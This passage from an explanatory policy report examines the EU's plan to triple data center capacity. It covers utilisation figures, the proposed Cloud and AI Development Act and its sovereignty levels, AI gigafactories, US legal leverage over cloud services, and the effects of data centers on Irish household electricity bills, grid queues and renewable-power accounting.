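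The industry association Bitkom counts 2,980 MW of data center capacity in Germany, according to AIDAQ's *Data centres in Germany* (2025). The German government's reply to questions in parliament, *Monitoring des Ausbaus von Rechenkapazität* (2026), puts electricity consumption at 21.3 TWh in 2025 and average PUE at 1.43. Together these figures imply that IT equipment drew about 57% of its capacity on average. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because the 21.3 TWh includes small server installations that the capacity figure may leave out. But for 35% to be right, those installations would have to use about 8 TWh, which seems a lot.

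The Dutch reports also have large gaps. Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025) found that facilities with 48% of the reported space gave no energy figures. By van Veen's count, American companies ultimately own 24 of the 27 facilities that omitted these figures. Techzine's *How much energy do Microsoft and Google consume?* reported that Microsoft and Google were among the companies that withheld data. The gaps affect estimates of installed capacity less than estimates of consumption, but they make it hard to check one against the other.

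Operators say some of the spare capacity is a safety reserve. The Dutch Data Center Association told Computer Weekly that data centers have two transformers in case one fails. If operators reported the capacity of both, even a full site with a PUE of 1.2 would score only about 42% on Leitmotiv's measure. It is unclear how many operators reported both. The association added that sites could manage with one transformer because they have emergency power, so by its own account some of the reserve is unnecessary.

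Other unused capacity already has a customer or is not yet ready for use. Sites open in stages, so *European data centre market*, a market report by the consultancy CIL, distinguishes the load a building is designed for from the smaller load available today. Cloud companies also reserve space years ahead. Leitmotiv points to a report that Microsoft had cancelled up to 2 GW of planned capacity worldwide in early 2025, which suggests that some reservations are only guesses about future demand.

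Opponents who say data centers are half empty and operators who say space is short can therefore both be right. If Microsoft rents a hall and leaves half of it unused, nobody else can use the space, and a smaller European cloud company looking for capacity would find a shortage. Rules against hoarding would help such a company sooner than new construction would, but those in the CADA bill would apply only inside acceleration zones. The bill would also set up a "EuroCloud Federation" through which governments could share idle public capacity.

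Even in the best case, fuller use would only delay the need for new buildings. If European data centers went from 50% to 80% use, they could do 1.6 times as much work, enough to cover about four years of growth at the Commission's projected 12% a year. Going from 35% to 80% would cover about seven years. The real gain would be smaller, because much of the empty space is under contract and older halls often cannot cool dense AI equipment.

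### Where the tripling target came from

Judging by the published record, the Commission set its target of tripling data center capacity before it gathered most of the evidence. The target appeared in the AI action plan of April 2025. The call for evidence for the new law (European Commission, 2025) already listed tripling as an objective when the public consultation opened that month.

There seems to be no published calculation that derives the Commission's target, three times today's capacity, from what Europeans will need. Consultants led by Technopolis carried out more than 60 interviews and received more than 250 survey replies for a study that, according to the Commission, estimated both existing capacity and future demand. The Commission had been consulting companies since October 2024, so it may have had early findings when it set the target. The consultation drew 436 responses, but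 the Commission told SOMO not to treat them as an opinion poll.

The impact assessment for the Cloud and AI Development Act appears to have needed three attempts to get a positive opinion from the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of such studies. The board's third opinion, *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), was positive but still asked for improvements.

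The Commission conceded in its reply to SOMO that evidence on how much existing capacity is in use "remains more incomplete". Article 15 of CADA would have the Commission monitor capacity, demand and the gap between them. This would be useful, but the Commission would be measuring the gap after deciding how much to build.

The target of tripling data center capacity could still be right. Demand for computing is growing, and according to Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*, European demand for data centers has exceeded supply for five years in a row. But capacity will probably triple eventually even without the new law, and there is little evidence that Europe needs this to happen several years sooner.

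Megawatts are also a crude measure of need. The German government, which wants to double the country's data center capacity by 2030, told parliament that it measures capacity only by the power available to IT equipment because that is the international standard. Newer chips do more computing per megawatt, so tripling the power would far more than triple the computing. Leitmotiv argues that the price of computing matters more than the number of buildings, since Germany has the most data center capacity in the EU but makes only average use of digital technology.

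### The AI gigafactories

Doubts about demand are most specific for the AI gigafactories. In February 2025, von der Leyen proposed four or five, each with 100,000 AI chips, as part of a €20 billion plan. Techzine reported that an informal call for interest drew 76 bids for 60 sites in 16 countries. The formal tender was then delayed at least twice. Borak (2026) reports in *Could a US-style backlash against data centers threaten the EU’s AI plans?* that by August 2026 the plan was for a €30 billion tender, which the EU announced during a heatwave and drought that had forced power plants to shut down.

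Many organizations want to build a gigafactory, but the 76 bids don't show whether anyone wants to rent one. Private investors are supposed to provide 65% of the money, so they need customers who commit in advance. European cloud companies complain that such commitments are scarce, according to a Reuters report on cash.ch. High-end chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. At $30,000 each, 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion and lose value quickly as better ones came out.

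Andreas Weiss, who runs the German internet association eco, told Reuters that Europe urgently needs AI computing but should start with smaller sites and expand them as demand grows. Bastian Koller of the University of Stuttgart's supercomputing center explained the lack of customers by saying that companies and public bodies are willing, but AI is changing too fast for them to estimate what they will need.

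Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer, would be an obvious customer for the gigafactories. Instead of waiting for them, it has announced a $1.2 billion investment in data centers in Sweden and raised money for another near Paris. Its plans are good evidence of demand for AI computing in Europe, though they are a bad sign for the gigafactories.

The Dutch government dropped the idea and told parliament in late March 2026 that it preferred AI infrastructure that grows with market demand. The full Dutch grid may have made the choice easier, since the national association had already said there was nowhere to put a large AI site.

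The German government will guarantee to buy computing time from a German consortium if one wins the tender. This would move risk from investors to taxpayers. It could still be a sensible purchase if universities and public services use the time, but the government has not said how much it would buy.

But the gigafactories are a small part of the planned expansion. At the earlier estimate of 100 MW each, five would add 0.5 GW, while tripling capacity would add about 25 GW. Even if each needed twice as much power, they would make up about 4% of the total. If they stood empty, a lot of public money would be wasted, but that would not mean Europe had too many ordinary data centers.

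Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier answered the doubts about demand by saying that the plan was about "sovereign compute", located where European law fully protects data and foreign governments cannot interfere. Eighteen members of the European Parliament asked how the gigafactories would reduce Europe's dependence if Nvidia alone supplied the chips. Regnier declined to address the question directly.

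### What control depends on

Whether a data center is under European control depends on where the data are, whose law applies to the company that holds them, who operates the site, and whose chips and AI models it uses. A site can be European in one of these respects and American in the others.

The main legal worry is the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that requires companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they possess or control, wherever they store it. Congress passed it to settle a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. American investigators had a warrant for the emails, but Microsoft argued that the warrant did not cover servers in Ireland.

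Under the law, American officials need a warrant or a similar legal order to access European servers, and companies can challenge the order on limited grounds. Customers can also encrypt their data and keep the keys. This works well for storage but less well for AI, because a server normally has to decrypt data to process it.

The CLOUD Act is about access to data. A foreign government could also cut off a service, for example through sanctions or export controls, and keeping the data in Europe would not prevent that.

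Three examples show how the answers differ:

| | Microsoft site in Amsterdam | American cloud run by a European partner | European provider with American chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data are | Netherlands | EU | EU |
| Whose law applies | EU and US | EU for the partner, US for its software supplier | EU, unless the provider also does business in the US |
| Who operates it | Microsoft | The partner | The provider |
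| Whose chips and models | Mostly American | Mostly American, plus American cloud software | American chips, any model the provider may run |

A US court could order Microsoft to hand over data from its Amsterdam site, even though Pure Data Centres owns the building. Investigators tried to get the emails in Dublin in a similar way. Because the site is in the Netherlands, Dutch authorities could inspect it and enforce European privacy law there, but they could not keep Microsoft's cloud running if the company had to stop operating it.

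In France, Orange and Capgemini own a company called Bleu that runs Microsoft's cloud software. If Microsoft has no access to the customers' data, it has little to hand over under the CLOUD Act. But Bleu still depends on Microsoft for updates and security fixes. If the US government barred Microsoft from supplying Bleu, the servers could keep running for a while but would become unsafe.

A European provider's installed chips would normally keep working after an export ban. The provider could not replace or add to them, so the ban would hurt more with each year it lasted. The effect would still be much slower than that of losing a rented service, which someone abroad can switch off overnight.

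### The American share of the market

Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control more than 70% of the European cloud market, according to the European Commission. That is their share of the market for cloud services, not of Europe's data or data centers. Europe also depends on American business software. The French association Cigref estimates that Europeans spend about €285 billion a year on American cloud services and business software, around 80% of their total spending on such products, cash.ch reported.

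A shortage of data centers does not explain the three companies' lead very well. Rene Buest, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, attributes it to the quality of their services, their head start and their ability to serve global customers in every region. Leitmotiv says the German provider Hetzner can be up to ten times cheaper than the three companies. If European clouds can be that much cheaper and still have only 15% of the market, their main problem is probably not the cost of space. Customers may need services that the cheaper companies do not offer, or may find it too difficult to switch.

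Two other EU laws address this more directly than building data centers would. The Data Act is meant to make switching between cloud providers easier. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission opened three investigations in November 2025, two of which could lead to stricter rules for particular cloud companies. SAP's warning also applies here: replacing American technology too quickly could disrupt European businesses before they have a workable alternative.

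### What CADA would require

CADA deals with control through its four levels of sovereignty, which apply to cloud services rather than to buildings:

- **Level 1.** The provider has a legal establishment in the EU, keeps customer data there and meets basic security and transparency requirements, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*.
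- **Level 2.** The provider adds safeguards against foreign influence and discloses where its software comes from.
- **Level 3.** The provider and all its subcontractors are free of control from outside the EU. Some staff also have to meet citizenship criteria, according to Jones Day.
- **Level 4.** The provider has full control of its software supply chain, and no foreign country can interfere at any point.

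Providers could assess themselves for level 1, while the higher levels would require an outside audit. As an exception, cloud services controlled from a non-EU country could qualify for level 3 if the Commission recognized that country as trustworthy enough. The CLOUD Act would make it hard to justify recognizing the United States, but the decision would also be political.

The Microsoft site could support a level 1 service and perhaps level 2. American companies seem to expect this, since their association, CCIA Europe, says that only levels 3 and 4 are closed to them. A European partner running American software might reach level 3, depending on whether the software supplier counts as a subcontractor. A fully European provider could reach level 3 and possibly level 4, even with American chips, because the requirements for level 4 are mainly about software.

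These levels would matter mostly to public bodies. According to Mondaq's *Cloud Computing, AI and EU Cloud Control*, all public bodies would have to use at least a level 1 service, and critical functions such as health, justice and defense would need level 2, 3 or 4, depending on a risk assessment. Mondaq includes gas and electricity among the sectors with this obligation. The Commission's summary of the bill states only that private companies in critical sectors may carry out a similar assessment.

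*Balancing sovereignty and innovation*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, calls tests of this kind blunt and arguably ineffective. Most private customers could still use any cloud they liked. The levels are also not tied to the acceleration zones, so a data center could get a faster permit in the name of sovereignty and then house only a level 1 service, or one with no level.

The largest gap concerns AI. The bill's definition of a cloud service covers delivering an AI system over the internet but not the system itself or the model behind it. A hospital could apparently buy AI through a highly rated European cloud and still depend on a model that an American company controls.

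### The models that disappeared for 19 days

That kind of dependence became a practical problem on 12 June 2026, nine days after the Commission proposed CADA, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the American company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced AI models. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

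European customers almost certainly lost access when Anthropic withdrew the models, since export controls are meant to restrict foreign access. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* describes the suspension as a concrete demonstration of the dependency that European policymakers had warned about. It is unclear how many European businesses relied on the two models or what the interruption cost them. Many could presumably have switched to an older Anthropic model or a competitor's.

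More data centers in Europe would not have kept the two models available. If the models had been running in Microsoft's Amsterdam building, Anthropic would still have had to obey the order. A European partner would have been in the same position, because it would have needed Anthropic's permission to run them and American export rules can apply to a technology abroad. A fully European provider with spare capacity could not have offered the models either, because it did not have them.

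A European provider could have offered a substitute, such as a model from Mistral or one that anyone can download. To do so, it would have needed spare chips at short notice, when other customers were looking for them too. Capacity under European control is valuable in such a case, and half-empty halls reserved by American companies do not provide it. But a reserve for essential services would require much less capacity than tripling the whole sector would add. Customers would also have to test the substitute beforehand, since software built around one model often works badly with another.

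CADA comes closest to addressing this problem with a measure separate from the tripling target. The measure would give selected European advanced AI projects priority access to computing time on the EU's public supercomputers. If one of these projects produced a model good enough to replace Anthropic's, Europe would also need data centers outside American control to run it.

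## Electricity grids and household bills

Data centers usually draw their electricity from the same grid as everyone else. Opponents say this raises household bills and leaves new homes, schools and factories unable to get a connection. Ireland is the best place to test the claim about bills, because data centers take a larger share of the electricity there than in any other European country and the official figures go back to 2015.

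### Ireland's figures

Ireland's CSO, the national statistics office, published these figures in July 2026:

| Year | Data centers' consumption (GWh) | Share of metered electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,240 | 5% |
| 2016 | 1,482 | 6% |
| 2017 | 1,762 | 7% |
| 2018 | 2,182 | 8% |
| 2019 | 2,490 | 9% |
| 2020 | 3,030 | 11% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 22% |
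| 2025 | 7,663 | 23% |

The shares of 21%, 22% and 23% are all official figures, but for different years. The 22% figure is for 2024, not 2025.

Sources also give different growth rates. Data centers' electricity consumption rose by 518% between 2015 and 2025. The CSO also gives 584%, which compares the first quarter of 2015 with the last quarter of 2025. Thorne and colleagues give 412% for 2015 to 2024, but the official figures show that increase for 2015 to 2023, and 462% for 2015 to 2024. Some news reports gave 360%. FactCheckNI, a fact-checking organization in Northern Ireland, found that the journalists had mistakenly calculated the growth in data centers' share of electricity instead of the growth in their consumption.

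The totals are less certain than they look. Electricity meters do not record what a building is for, so the CSO identifies data centers by searching for operators' names and investigating unusually large customers. It also counts only metered electricity, not power that sites generate for themselves. Since a few large sites use most of the electricity, neither problem is likely to change the totals much.

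Data centers accounted for 85% of the growth in Irish electricity demand between 2015 and 2023, according to the *Review of Large Energy Users Connection Policy* by Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU). From 2023 to 2025 their share of the growth was about 55%, because their own growth slowed and other customers' demand picked up. Data centers are the main reason for the rise in Irish demand, which may have raised bills.

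### Three ways to change a bill

A large new electricity user can affect household bills through wholesale prices, the cost of new power lines, and how the network's fixed costs are shared.

Power plants offer their electricity hour by hour, and the wholesale market takes the cheapest offers first. The most expensive plant needed sets the price they all receive. If wind farms and other cheap plants can supply 3,000 MW in a particular hour and customers want 2,900 MW, the price is low. If a data center then draws another 200 MW, a gas plant has to start, and everyone pays the gas plant's price for all the electricity they use in that hour. The same data center might make hardly any difference in an hour when gas was already setting the price.

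Network companies recover the cost of new lines and substations from their customers over decades. But much of the existing network costs the same however much electricity flows through it, so when another customer starts paying toward it, the others have less to pay.

In a simple example of these two network effects, a region's network costs €100 million a year and its customers use 2,000 GWh. That is €50 per megawatt-hour, so a household that uses 4 MWh a year pays €200. The 100 MW site from the earlier sections then connects to the network and uses 569 GWh a year. It pays only €15 per megawatt-hour, or about €8.5 million a year, because large users connect at high voltage and use little of the local network.

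| | Before | Few new lines | Many new lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing network | €100m | €100m | €100m |
| New lines, per year | – | €5m | €20m |
| Paid by the data center | – | €8.5m | €8.5m |
| Left for other customers | €100m | €96.5m | €111.5m |
| Household's network charge | €200 | €193 | €223 |

The household gains if the data center pays more than the €8.5 million a year it adds to the network's costs. If the developer abandons the project after the network company has built the €20 million of lines, the household pays €240.

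People who expect data centers to lower bills usually assume that the grid is expanding anyway. BCG, a consultancy, argues in *To Cut Electricity Bills, Britain Needs to Use More, Not Less* that large new users can help pay for investment Britain is already making. Boswall gives figures in a blog post, *Data Centres' Dilution Dividend*. The yearly cost of Britain's transmission network will rise from £8.92 billion in 2026/27 to £13.63 billion in 2030/31, and electricity users will pay almost 88% of the later figure. If new data centers paid 5% of the users' share, other users would save around £600 million a year, provided the data centers needed no further lines.

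That last condition is hard to meet in places like Dublin and Amsterdam, where the grid is already full, and easier in a region with spare capacity on its power lines, perhaps because a factory has closed.

### The estimate of €360 per household

Irish campaigners often say that data centers cost the average household €360 between 2015 and 2023. The figure, from *The Cost of Data Centres* (Fearon, 2026), covers only the wholesale price of electricity. Friends of the Earth Ireland and the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels commissioned the work from Seán Fearon, an ecological economist at the Autonomous University of Barcelona who works on postgrowth.

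The method is called residual demand modeling. Residual demand is what remains for gas and other conventional plants to supply after wind and solar have supplied what they can. Fearon used hourly data, according to CUSP's *The Cost of Data Centres* (2026), a summary from a research center where Fearon is a fellow. The calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Work out how the wholesale price varied with residual demand.
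2. Subtract the data centers' consumption from demand, hour by hour.
3. Estimate the lower price that the market would have reached without them.
4. Apply the difference to the electricity that households used.

Data centers raise electricity demand day and night, so gas sets the price more often. The effect on bills was largest when gas was expensive. Friends of the Earth Ireland's *The cost of data centre growth in Ireland* reports that data centers added 8.5% to household bills in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

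The €360 is a total for nine years, or €40 a year. Across about two million households, it comes to €715 million, the other figure that campaigners use. The Journal's *Ireland's data centre energy drain* also reports €715 million but only €263 per household, which would require 2.7 million households, more than Ireland has. That number is close to the country's 2.6 million electricity meters, so the €263 may have been calculated per meter, including those of businesses.

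Households paid the €715 million to electricity producers. Part of it will have gone abroad to pay for gas, but some of the producers are Irish, so Thorne and colleagues go too far when they write that data centers drained the money from the Irish economy.

The mechanism is sound. *Irish electricity prices reflect several key trends*, by the ESRI, an economic research institute in Dublin, confirms that Irish prices follow gas prices. The weak point is the comparison with a hypothetical Ireland without data centers. If that Ireland had the same wind farms and power plants as the real one, it would have a lot of spare capacity and low prices. But with less demand, investors would have built less, and the owners of old plants might have closed them sooner. Fearon's figure therefore probably overstates the long-run effect on wholesale prices.

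*On the predictability of the effects of data centers electricity demand shocks* (Crampes and Estache, 2026) models what happens when data centers enter an electricity market. It finds that existing users are likely to be worse off in the short run and to recover later. In Ireland, however, data centers have used more electricity every year since 2015, so demand has kept rising before existing users could recover from the previous increase.

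Households also got some money back through one renewable support scheme, under which wind farms pay a rebate when market prices are high. In 2022/23, each household received a credit of €89. A calculation based on wholesale prices alone would leave out this credit, although data centers caused only part of the high prices behind it.

There seems to be no rival estimate in euros. The closest thing to a contrary view is from Northern Ireland's energy regulator, which answered questions from FactCheckNI because the whole island shares one wholesale market. It said that higher demand could push prices up, by bringing in more expensive plants, or down, by allowing the grid to use more renewable electricity. It considered the effect of data centers hard to separate from gas prices, the weather and everything else. This is a reason to doubt the precision of the €360 but not to think that the true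 figure is zero. (If Fearon is right, households in Northern Ireland have probably paid more too.)

Fearon also projects extra costs for 2025 to 2034. The Irish Examiner's *Report warns of higher energy costs in the next decade* gives them as €295 per household in the low case, €461 in the middle case and €644 in the high case. Campaigners' headline figure of €1.43 billion for the same decade is consistent with the high case. With 2.2 million households, the middle case would total about €1 billion. Fearon describes the whole study as a modeling exercise, not a prediction.

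### What Irish households pay for the network

The wholesale estimate leaves out network charges, which have caused a separate argument. In July 2025 the regulator published a draft plan for 2026 to 2030. According to CRU's *Price Review Six Impact Analysis Note* (2025), the plan would raise a typical household's yearly network charge from €374 in 2024/25 to between €404 and €454 in 2029/30, an increase of 8% to 21%. The charge for an extra-large user, such as a big data center, would fall by 3% to 18%.

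Lynn Boylan, a member of the European Parliament for the opposition party Sinn Féin, calls this a subsidy for big tech. Her *Households forced to pay more to subsidise energy bills for big companies* says that under the final decision households will pay 15% to 28% more and extra-large users 6% to 20% less. Her household figures look right, since they would mean an extra €56 to €105 a year and the ESRI's own range is €59 to €106, according to the Irish Examiner's *Irish households had highest electricity prices in Europe in 2024*.

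Households are not necessarily paying for the data centers' discount, because the two kinds of customer use different parts of the network. In the more expensive version of the draft plan, a household's charge for local distribution lines rises by €87, while its charge for the high-voltage transmission network falls by €28. Large users depend mostly on the high-voltage network, so they get the reduction without much of the increase. Charges in the starting year were also unusually high because they included the cost of emergency measures to prevent power shortages.

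The increase for households mainly pays for investment in cleaner electricity (€46), more secure networks (€41) and offshore wind connections (€21). Boylan fairly objects that the regulator lists twelve cost drivers without mentioning data centers, but the list sorts costs by purpose rather than by customer. Some of the money for "secure and resilient networks" presumably goes on meeting demand from data centers, though the list does not show how much.

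Her argument is stronger for the emergency measures, which Ireland needed partly because demand had grown so fast, and most of that growth came from data centers. In 2022 the regulator planned to recover €100 million through new tariffs that employers opposed. It instead spread the cost over all customers, according to The Irish Times' *Large users will pay 10% more for peak-time electricity use* (2022). Divided evenly over all the electricity used that year, €100 million comes to about €13 for a household that uses 4 MWh.

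The regulator has pointed out that large users have paid somewhat more in the last five years than they did before. Lynn Boylan replies in *CRU plan means households pay more* that households had subsidized these users for over a decade before that through a "rebalancing" of charges.

Fergal Mulligan, who chairs the regulator, told a parliamentary committee in May 2026 that data centers currently "carry their fair proportion of network charges", according to Irish Examiner's *Customer energy bills are not bearing a 'disproportionate brunt' from data centres*. A few months earlier, ESRI (2025) had told parliament that Irish tariffs do not reflect costs. That does not necessarily mean data centers pay too little, since they could also be paying too much. The regulator is now reviewing how it divides network costs, and until it finishes, there is little evidence for either Mulligan's assurance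 or Boylan's accusation.

Network charges for a typical household are rising by about €41 for the year from October 2026, according to the regulator, CRU. That is roughly the same as Fearon's average yearly figure for the wholesale effect. CRU puts network charges at about 30% of a household's energy costs. On that basis, a typical bill is around €1,250, and €40 is about 3% of it. Data centers have probably made Irish electricity more expensive, but dependence on gas is a bigger reason that Irish households pay some of the highest prices in Europe.

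Thorne and colleagues expect the Irish pattern to spread across Europe. The effect on wholesale prices should be much weaker in most countries, because data centers use only about 2.5% of the EU's electricity and the continental grids are better connected than Ireland's. Network costs are harder to predict, since they depend on whether a particular site needs new lines.

### How homes end up waiting behind a server hall

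Grid operators have traditionally allocated connections on a first come, first served basis. A developer asks for a certain amount of power, and the operator reserves the capacity if its lines and substations can deliver it. Later applicants can have only what is left. The rule is easy to defend in court because the operator does not have to judge which customer matters more.

Suppose a data center developer reserves all 100 MW of a substation's spare capacity in January. In June a builder asks for 3 MW, enough for perhaps a thousand homes with heat pumps. The builder has to wait until the operator expands the substation, which can take years. The data center may draw only 20 MW when it first opens, but the operator cannot give the other 80 MW to the homes because the developer has a right to use it at any time.

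Data center developers also tend to apply for power before they have planning permission or customers, because power is the hardest thing for them to get. A housing association or a school board typically applies once it has a site and a budget, and by then the grid capacity may be gone.

Some requests for grid connections are speculative. Applying costs little compared with what a connection is worth, so a developer can apply in several places for a single project, or get a connection and sell the site to someone else. In France, according to Thorne and colleagues, the government has announced 63 data centers that would need 28.6 GW. The European Commission expects the whole EU to add about 30 GW by 2036. Unless nearly all of Europe's growth is in France, many of these projects will never reach full size. They can still delay other projects if they have reserved the power.

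Operators can reduce the problem with deposits, deadlines for starting construction, and rules that take back unused capacity. They can also favor some customers over others. Britain has considered faster connections for data centers, but Energy UK, the energy industry's trade association, warns in its *Response to Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres* (2026) that this could divert resources from the grid reinforcement that renewable plants and other important customers need. The association also sees benefits in data centers, including spreading network costs more widely.

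### The Dutch schools and the Finnish contracts

The best-known claim of crowding out is that homes and 50 schools and daycare centers in the Netherlands could not go ahead because a large data center had priority on the grid. Thorne and colleagues do not name the data center, the town or the grid operator responsible. They cite a warning from TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, that the power demand of data centers threatens grid security, but this does not confirm that a data center delayed the schools.

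The claim is still plausible, because a large data center can easily take all the spare capacity at one substation, even though the sector uses less than 5% of the country's electricity. But "priority" is misleading if the data center simply applied first, since any other applicant would have been treated the same way. In 2024 the Dutch regulator allowed grid operators to move socially important projects, including homes and schools, up the queue. These projects can pass others that are still waiting, but they can't take capacity from a data center that already has a contract.

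To settle the matter, the regional grid operator would have to publish when each project applied, how much power it asked for and which substation it needed. Figures on how much of its reserved power the data center uses would also help. Leitmotiv estimates that computing equipment fills only about 40% of Dutch data center capacity. Even if that estimate is somewhat too low, it suggests that some of the power the schools need is reserved but unused.

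Thorne and colleagues say that data centers in Marseille have halted the electrification of the port and its ferries. If so, crowding out other electricity users also harms the environment, because the ships keep burning fuel.

Finland's national grid operator, Fingrid, has forecast that the country would use almost 40% more electricity if all projects that have already signed for a grid connection were built and fully used, according to DW. Finland uses roughly 85 TWh a year, so the increase would be more than 30 TWh, nearly half of what all the EU's data centers used in 2024. DW mentions the forecast in a passage about data centers, but "all projects" may also include factories.

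Fingrid's forecast depends on the planned consumption materializing. A signed agreement is firmer than a request, but developers can still cancel, build less or take many years to fill a site. If half of the planned consumption never materialized, the increase would be about 20%. Fingrid still has to take the full amount seriously because it has promised to deliver it.

UCC's *Hannah Daly speaks at Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study of what would happen if Ireland added 5.8 GW of data center capacity, a figure from a market survey. At a load factor of 65%, the new sites would use 33 TWh a year, as much as all of Ireland's metered customers used in 2025. The 5.8 GW figure measures developers' interest, and few of them have had to commit money.

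### Who pays for new lines

A data center can raise or lower its neighbors' bills, depending on how the country charges developers for grid upgrades. The table applies four charging methods to the earlier example when the data center needs new lines that cost €20 million a year. The household previously paid €200.

| Method | Household's charge if the data center opens | If the developer cancels after the lines are built |
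|---|---|---|
| All customers share the cost of the new lines | €223 | €240 |
| As above, but the developer guarantees its normal charges | €223 | €223 |
| As in the first row, plus a surcharge of €10 per MWh on data centers | €212 | €240 |
| The developer pays for the new lines in advance | €183 | €200 |

Making developers pay for grid upgrades in advance protects households best. Households even gain, because the data center still contributes to the cost of the existing network. However, the first developer to arrive may pay for a line that others later use, and the system can favor the largest companies, which can afford the bill. One fix is to make later users refund part of the cost. Another is to charge the developer only for the part of an upgrade that other customers do not need.

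A guarantee covers only the risk that the developer leaves. It discourages speculative requests, because a developer who must pay for 100 MW whether or not they use it will think carefully before requesting it.

A surcharge is easy to explain but raises less than people might expect. Oireachtas (2022), an official reply published by Ireland's parliament, calculated that a surcharge of €10 per megawatt-hour would have raised about €40 million from data centers in 2021. The same surcharge would raise €77 million on their 2025 consumption. The reply also warned that a surcharge on one industry could break the EU's state aid rules. Higher charges at peak demand avoid that problem because they can apply to every large user, and they give data centers a reason to use batteries when the grid is under strain.

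Some developers would rather build their own lines to a wind farm or power plant. An Irish parliamentary committee has warned that a data center with a private line could still rely on the public grid as a backup, according to the Irish Examiner's *Private Wires Bill must be climate‑proofed, committee warns*. Households and small businesses might then pay for public lines that are kept ready for the data center but rarely used by it. A charge for reserved capacity would solve most of this problem, since it would apply even in months when the data center drew no power from the grid.

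These charges would have little effect on the wholesale price of electricity. Even a data center that has paid the full cost of its new line can raise that price if its demand brings a gas plant into the market when wind and solar output are low. Ireland's latest connection rules address this more directly by requiring large new data centers to provide their own generation and to match at least 80% of their yearly demand with new renewable power, according to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026).

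## Gas, renewable power and energy independence

A data center could meet Ireland's 80% renewable power rule and still run on gas through many windless nights, because the rule applies to the total over a whole year. This weakens the operators' claim that data centers make Europe more energy independent.

### When a contract adds a power plant

The 100 MW example site uses 569 GWh a year, about the output of a 217 MW wind farm. Suppose its operator signs a power purchase agreement (PPA) with a wind farm of that size. The effect on fuel imports depends on the wind farm:

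- **It is already running.** The contract changes only who can claim the power. Total demand has still risen by 569 GWh, and other plants, some of them gas plants, have to meet it.
- **Its developer would have built it anyway**, perhaps with a government subsidy. Europe gets no more wind power than it was going to have, and the data center's demand comes on top.
- **It cannot get a loan without the contract.** The contract adds 569 GWh a year of new supply, so over the year the data center covers its own consumption.

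Analysts call a plant "additional" if it would not exist without the contract to buy its power. This is hard to prove, since nobody can observe what the developer would otherwise have done. A long contract signed before construction is fairly good evidence that an unsubsidized plant is additional, while a short contract for power from an old hydroelectric dam is evidence that the dam is not.

Beyond Fossil Fuels' *System Overload* (2025) warns that data centers can raise emissions elsewhere when they rely on existing or already planned wind and solar plants. The group calculated that new data centers would take almost 20% of the EU's new renewable power by 2030 if they used only renewable plants that were already planned.

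New renewable plants built for data centers can leave less room for plants that would serve others. In one large Spanish region, according to Thorne and colleagues, plants supplying only data centers would take up to 32% of the land set aside for renewable energy. A factory or town that wanted a solar farm would have fewer places to put it.

### Yearly certificates and hourly matching

European countries issue a certificate, called a guarantee of origin, for each megawatt-hour of renewable electricity. The power plant's owner can sell the certificate separately from the electricity, often to a buyer in another country. The example site could buy 569,000 certificates a year from Norwegian dams and report that it ran entirely on renewable power. The dams would have produced the same electricity anyway. At €1 each, the certificates would cost €569,000 a year, about 1% of what the site might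 pay for its electricity.

Certificates from a new plant are better, but the timing is still a problem. Suppose the example site draws a steady 65 MW and has a contract with a new solar farm that produces as much electricity each day as the site uses:

| | Day (10 hours) | Night (14 hours) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site's consumption | 650 MWh | 910 MWh | 1,560 MWh |
| Solar farm's output | 1,560 MWh | 0 | 1,560 MWh |
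| Solar power produced while the site needs it | 650 MWh | 0 | 650 MWh |

The site is 100% renewable if the operator compares total electricity use with the solar farm's total output, but only 42% if it compares them hour by hour. If gas plants run at night, they supply the other 58%. The solar farm's daytime surplus helps supply other customers, and it saves gas if gas plants would otherwise have been running. On a sunny afternoon, it may only displace power from other solar farms.

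The EU label grades data centers only on energy and water efficiency, so even a site that burned gas around the clock could get two As. Mereu reports that operators could use yearly certificates to raise the renewable share shown beside the grades. A site that runs on gas at night could therefore show an A next to a renewable share of 100%.

The renewable share does little to distinguish one data center from another. A factsheet from eu-LISA, an agency that runs large IT systems for the EU, gives an EU average of 90%, and the trade association EUDCA says its industry gets 94% of its energy from renewables. If those percentages can include yearly certificates, most operators would only need to buy a few more to meet the proposed requirement of 100% by 2030.

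Beyond Fossil Fuels wants a stricter test that requires additional renewable power from the same grid in the same hour. The German eco alliance objects to the cost, and it has a point about the last few percent, because covering every windless week takes large batteries or plants that stand idle most of the year. For the same money, a company might save more fuel by paying for a new solar farm in a country that burns a lot of coal. That supports flexibility about the hour, but it doesn't justify accepting certificates from old dams.

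National rules are already stricter than the EU's. Ireland gives developers six years to meet its requirement for new renewable power, and Spain has approved its own 80% rule, according to Capital's *Infrastructura pentru inteligență artificială pune presiune pe rețeaua de electricitate în UE*. The Romanian magazine also reports that a Commission draft leaked in late November encourages operators to invest in renewable power but sets no minimum share. This is hard to reconcile with the 100% requirement in the Commission's September consultation. Either the two documents concern different measures or the Commission is reconsidering the requirement.

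### What Beyond Fossil Fuels projects

Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Big tech/big threat* (2026) estimates that tripling the EU's data center capacity would raise the centers' annual electricity consumption from 119.4 TWh to 358.2 TWh by 2032. The increase of almost 239 TWh is slightly more than Spain uses in a year. El Folio's *Los centros de datos podrían costar 73.560 millones a la UE* (2026) reports that the expansion would cost an extra €73.6 billion between 2027 and 2032, with €28.8 billion for grids and €44.8 billion for gas.

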